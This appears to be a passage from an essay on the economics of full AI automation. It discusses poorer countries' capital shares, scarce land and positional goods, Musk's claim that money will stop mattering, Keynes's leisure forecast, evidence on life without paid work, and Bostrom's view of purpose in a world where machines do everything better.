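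The letter has only four sentences (Associated Press, 2026). It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make AI complement people and benefit society (quoted in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). It proposes no tax, fund or payment, which probably helps explain why people who disagree about all three could sign it. Trammell considers the aim of making AI complement people hopeless in the long run. If firms can build machines that replace people, and wages keep rising, replacing people will eventually become profitable.

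### Countries that own little AI or robot capital

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers and few machines, so imported equipment and methods made those workers much more productive. Trammell argues that full automation would end this catch-up. Investors would no longer need the workers, and each country's income would depend on how much capital its people owned at the start.

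Suppose a country has 10 percent of the world's people, receives 3 percent of the world's income and owns 1 percent of its capital. If nearly all income went to capital, the country's share of world income would fall from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Its people would be poorer than they are now until world output had tripled. If output rose a hundredfold, their average income would be about 33 times what it is now, but only about a tenth of the world average, down from about a third.

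Natural resources would help a few places. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workforce. But resources provide only about 5 percent of world income, which could not support all the poorer countries even if they owned every mine and well. Foreigners own about half of those in South Africa. Growiec and colleagues point out that a country's people miss out on the profits from foreign-owned AI just as they would if an independent AI system kept the profits for itself. A government could tax the foreign owners, but they could easily build their next factory elsewhere.

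Poorer countries could instead buy shares in foreign companies before automation, through a public fund like the one described above, but that is hard for governments that already struggle to pay for schools and clinics. Aid could do much more. If the output of rich countries rose 100-fold, 1 percent of it would equal everything those countries produce today. Rich countries now give well under 1 percent of their output, and the people who would need the money have no vote in the countries that would have to send it.

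## Ask what stays scarce and how people would live

Even a generous income can buy only what exists. Machine labour can multiply some goods almost without limit and others hardly at all:

| Kind of good | Can machines make more of it? | Price compared with incomes | Satisfaction as output grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods and digital services | Yes | Falls, often to almost nothing | Rises, then levels off |
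| Land in wanted places | Hardly | Roughly keeps pace | Changes little, and falls with crowding |
| Positional goods, such as rank | No | Keeps pace or rises faster | Stays the same on average |
| Other people's time and attention | No, but people without jobs have more to give | Depends on who needs to sell it | Could rise |

A good can also be plentiful while a related one is scarce. Anyone can read the course materials that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put online for free, but the number of places there stays small. MIT stressed that the free materials were not an MIT education. Donald Hirsch uses this example in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, in a reflection on the work of his father, the economist Fred Hirsch.

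### Land in wanted places

Suppose 1,000 households want one of a town's 100 homes with a sea view, and the 100 highest bidders rent them for $20,000 a year. If every income rose tenfold and households kept bidding the same share of their income, the rent would rise to $200,000 and the same households would live there. If some incomes rose much more than others, some of the homes would go to different households.

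American cities have seen something similar. Gyourko, Mayer and Sinai (2013), in *Superstar Cities*, found that homes in the most expensive cities cost twice the national average in 1950 and four times the average in 2000. After inflation, prices rose 3.5 percent a year in San Francisco, or 5.7-fold over 50 years, and 0.5 percent a year in Buffalo, or 1.3-fold. They argue that the number of rich households grew nationally while some places could add few homes, so richer newcomers outbid the residents even if the place was no better.

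Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, dispute that limits on building explain why house prices rise more in some cities than in others. Between 2000 and 2020, the same growth in local incomes went with the same growth in prices and in the number of homes, whether a city was rated easy or hard to build in. They accept that limits on building almost certainly matter within a neighbourhood. On their estimates, a 1 percent rise in a city's house prices goes with about 1 percent more homes, so a whole city is far from being a fixed input, though a particular hillside is much closer to one.

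Full automation could also change where people want to live. Home buyers in San Francisco pay partly to be near good jobs, and that part of the price should shrink if the jobs disappear. Faster transport would bring more of the coast within reach. Homes with the best views would still be scarce, because building too many on the same hill would spoil the view.

### Fred Hirsch's argument about rank

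In the narrow sense, positional goods are goods people value because others have less of them. Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used it more broadly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without lowering their quality. These include Old Master paintings, beaches and top jobs as well as status symbols.

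Hirsch argued that once growth has satisfied ordinary needs, people turn to positional goods, which growth cannot supply. When too many people want the same thing, it may become crowded, as when a new suburb cuts an older one off from the countryside. If owners can keep others out, the highest bidders get it. If employers choose the best qualified, everyone has to study longer to compete for the same number of top jobs, and much of this effort is wasted.

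There is good evidence that people are less satisfied with their houses when they compare them with bigger ones. *The McMansion Effect* (Bellet, 2019) combined three decades of surveys with the locations of three million American suburban houses. Owners became less satisfied with their own homes after builders put up very large ones nearby, though they liked their neighbourhoods as much as before. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Bigger isn't always better*, large houses that were out of sight, or already there when the owner moved in, had no such effect. This makes it less likely that something else about those suburbs explains the result. When nearby large houses were 10 percent bigger, owners borrowed money to extend their own by an average of 1.2 percent.

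It does not follow that people will spend more and more of their income on rank. In *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998) point out that rank becomes more expensive as everyone gets richer, so people may give up on it. In their simplest model, a person's satisfaction is

U = c^γ/γ + s^γ/γ

where c is the person's consumption and s is that consumption divided by the average. The number γ (below 1, and not zero) describes how well consumption and status replace each other. If everyone's consumption rises together, the part of the benefit of extra spending that comes from status, relative to the part that comes from the goods themselves, changes in proportion to 1/c^γ. After a hundredfold rise, status matters a tenth as much as before if γ is 0.5, and ten times as much if γ is −0.5.

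Nobody has measured γ well enough to choose between these. History does not show that status-seeking began with wealth. Brekke and colleagues cite the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, whose chiefs burned blankets and canoes to outdo their rivals. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, calls Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. That seems right for a society still short of ordinary goods, but Hirsch's argument would be much stronger after a hundredfold rise in consumption.

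### Other people's time

In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod, whom Tyssedal discusses, gave mansions with large staffs as an example of wealth that most people could never have. Robots could change that, and Binder lists custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care among the things that cheap production would make newly accessible.

Human company would still be limited, because every hour of attention that someone receives is an hour that someone else gives. There could be much more of it than now, since full automation would free as much as about 2,000 hours a year for each full-time worker. Its price would depend on who needed money. Few people would wait on strangers without very high pay if everyone had a good income, but the rich could hire people cheaply if most had nothing else to sell.

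Audiences are scarcer still, because one singer can reach a billion people but those people cannot each have an audience of a billion. Imas notes that billionaires already spend a lot of time online trying to get people to hear their thoughts.

### Whether money would stop mattering

Elon Musk expects money to stop mattering. He reasons that robots will make so much that output will outgrow the supply of money, prices will fall, and nobody will need currency (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*). He told The Economist that "Money won't matter in 2036", according to Arise News.

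Falling prices make each dollar buy more, but they don't make money irrelevant, because people still use dollars for whatever is not free. The date is also much too early. On Binder's figures, even if full automation were complete today, households would consume only about ten times as much in 2036 as they do now. Living standards in rich countries have already risen more than that since 1800, and money still matters.

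Musk could be right about daily shopping. Most people in rich countries don't think about the price of light before pressing a switch, and they might come to treat clothes and furniture the same way. But a society would still need to decide whether its steel goes into homes or factories, and who gets the house on the beach, and prices are the usual way to decide both. Ownership would probably matter more than it does now. When Musk was asked about becoming a trillionaire, he replied that the sum just represents a percentage of some companies. If machines did all the work, the owners of those companies would decide what the machines made.

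### Rationing without prices

Governments could share out scarce things in other ways. They could allocate the 100 homes with a sea view by lottery, or let each of the 1,000 households use one for 36 days a year. They could also give places to the people who scored best on a test, though that would bring back the waste Hirsch described.

Donald Hirsch discusses giving each resident of London a voucher for a fixed amount of road space, or each country a permit to emit carbon in proportion to its population. If people could trade the vouchers, those who cared least about driving would sell to those who cared most. But poorer people would probably sell more often, and a voucher that anyone can trade is close to money.

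Another method is to guarantee everyone a minimum and charge for the rest. South African water law sets aside enough in each river basin for basic human needs and for the river itself, according to another of Hirsch's sons, Philip. The same approach could work for energy if meeting demand would take more land for power stations and solar farms than people were willing to give up. Auctioning land and views and sharing the proceeds equally among everyone seems better than banning trade in them, provided incomes are not too unequal to begin with.

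### How far off material plenty is

Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output. World Bank figures for 2024 allow a rough check. Output per person, adjusted for price differences between countries, was about $24,000 worldwide and $86,000 in the United States, so giving everyone the American average would take about 3.6 times today's output. Ten times today's output would provide about $240,000 per person, or 2.8 times the American average, which is a reasonable level for a wealthy American.

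If households consumed half of output, as in Binder's model, their consumption would reach 3.6 times today's level after about seven and a half years of full automation and ten times today's level after about ten years, which matches Binder's own estimate of a decade or so. These dates assume that every country's economy grows at this pace and that people share the output equally. The second assumption is much less likely to hold. Even if both held, not everyone could have the parts of a wealthy American's life that depend on location or rank.

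Post-scarcity in the modest sense of meeting everyone's basic needs does not require such growth. The official US poverty line for a family of four is about $8,000 a person, a third of what the world already produces per person. About 800 million people still live on less than $3 a day. Paying each of them $3 a day would cost less than 0.5 percent of world output. Full automation would remove the work of meeting basic needs, but it would not by itself ensure that the output was shared.

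Post-scarcity in the stronger sense means that most goods are nearly free. A good that takes 5 percent of a household's budget would take 0.5 percent after a tenfold rise in output and 0.05 percent after a hundredfold rise, if the household bought the same amount and the good's price fell in line with other prices. On Binder's figures, manufactured goods could therefore be nearly free between 10 and 16 years after full automation, but homes in popular places would not be.

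### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes predicted an age of leisure in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He forecast that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work.

The forecast about living standards came true early. Output per person is now about seven times its 1929 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain. Working hours fell much less. According to OECD figures, the average worker now works about 1,800 hours a year in the United States, or 35 a week, and about 1,340 in Germany, or 26 a week. People have not left work in large numbers either. Imas told Patel that the share of Americans of prime working age with a job was higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000.

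One explanation is that most people never received the gains. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off have taken most of the growth in productivity since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) also gives inequality as the main reason, because the typical family's income has grown much more slowly than the average. Inequality can't be the whole explanation, though, because many highly paid people work very long hours.

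Another explanation is that people want more as they get richer. Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from the desire to feel superior, which may have no limit. He expected absolute needs to be satisfied soon, but people came to need new things, such as foreign holidays and new medicines. Competition for positional goods probably also increases what people want. Donald Hirsch observes that when most couples have two earners, they bid against each other for the same well-placed homes, so each family has to work more to keep its place.

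The gap in working hours between Germany and the United States suggests that laws, taxes and union agreements matter too, since both countries are rich enough for much shorter weeks. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes. All of them concern people who can choose to earn more by working longer. Under full automation many people might not have that choice, so Keynes's mistake about hours is weak evidence that they would go on working.

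### Evidence on life without paid work

Keynes dreaded the change to a life without work. He called the wealthy of his time the "advance guard" of that life and thought most of them had failed disastrously at it. Researchers now have better evidence, but none of it comes from a society in which nobody needs a job.

**Cash payments.** In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the others and earned roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year less, not counting the payments. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Rogelberg notes that the payments reduced stress and food insecurity,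 but those gains faded after the first year. The trial is weak evidence about life without work, because $1,000 a month is too little to live on and recipients knew the payments would end.

**Lottery wins.** Swedish lotteries offer a cleaner test of permanent wealth because chance decides who wins. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize, or about $1,100 a year for a $100,000 win. Five to 22 years later, people who had won large prizes reported being more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But most winners kept working, and they had become richer than their neighbours, an advantage nobody would gain if everyone became rich together.

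**Unemployment.** In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. People had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also poor, and had lost work that everyone around them still respected. In a later German study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their days changed little. This suggests that the shame of thinking they should be working had made them much less satisfied. People would not feel that shame if nobody had a job.

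**Retirement.** Retired people live without work and without stigma, but the evidence on their health is mixed. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 percent just after they turn 62, when they can first claim a state pension and many stop working. Other studies find that retirement improves health. Retired people are older than most, and they have savings, friends and memories from a career, which a 20-year-old who never had a job would lack.

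Judging from this evidence, most adults could probably cope with a secure income and no job, particularly if their friends were in the same position. We can conclude much less from it about young people, who would need a reason other than getting a job to learn difficult things.

### Purpose when machines do everything better

Musk has raised a harder problem, whether life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than people, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines it in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to do paid work, from deep redundancy, in which there is little practical reason to do anything oneself. Under shallow redundancy, people could still cook, keep fit and bring up children. Under deep redundancy, a machine would choose people's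 furniture better than they could, a drug would replace exercise, and a robot might be a more patient parent.

Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could enjoy pleasure, rich experiences and activities that are worth doing for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Choosing to get a ball into a hole gives a golfer a real reason to practise. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. For example, a friend might want a cake that you baked, and a robot's cake would not satisfy that wish even if it were better.

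A sceptic can object that artificial purposes are hollow because players know they can stop at any time without consequence. Work, unlike golf, gives many people the sense that someone depends on them. This objection is strong against games played alone but weaker against team games, where players who stay at home let their teammates down. It is weakest in the case of the friend who wants the cake, because that purpose depends on another person's wishes, which no machine can satisfy.

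Full automation as defined here would bring shallow redundancy long before deep redundancy. Keynes expected people in that position to be "only too glad to have small duties and tasks and routines", and proposed sharing out the remaining work. Many of the remaining tasks would be ones people had chosen to keep, such as coaching a children's team or sitting with a dying relative.
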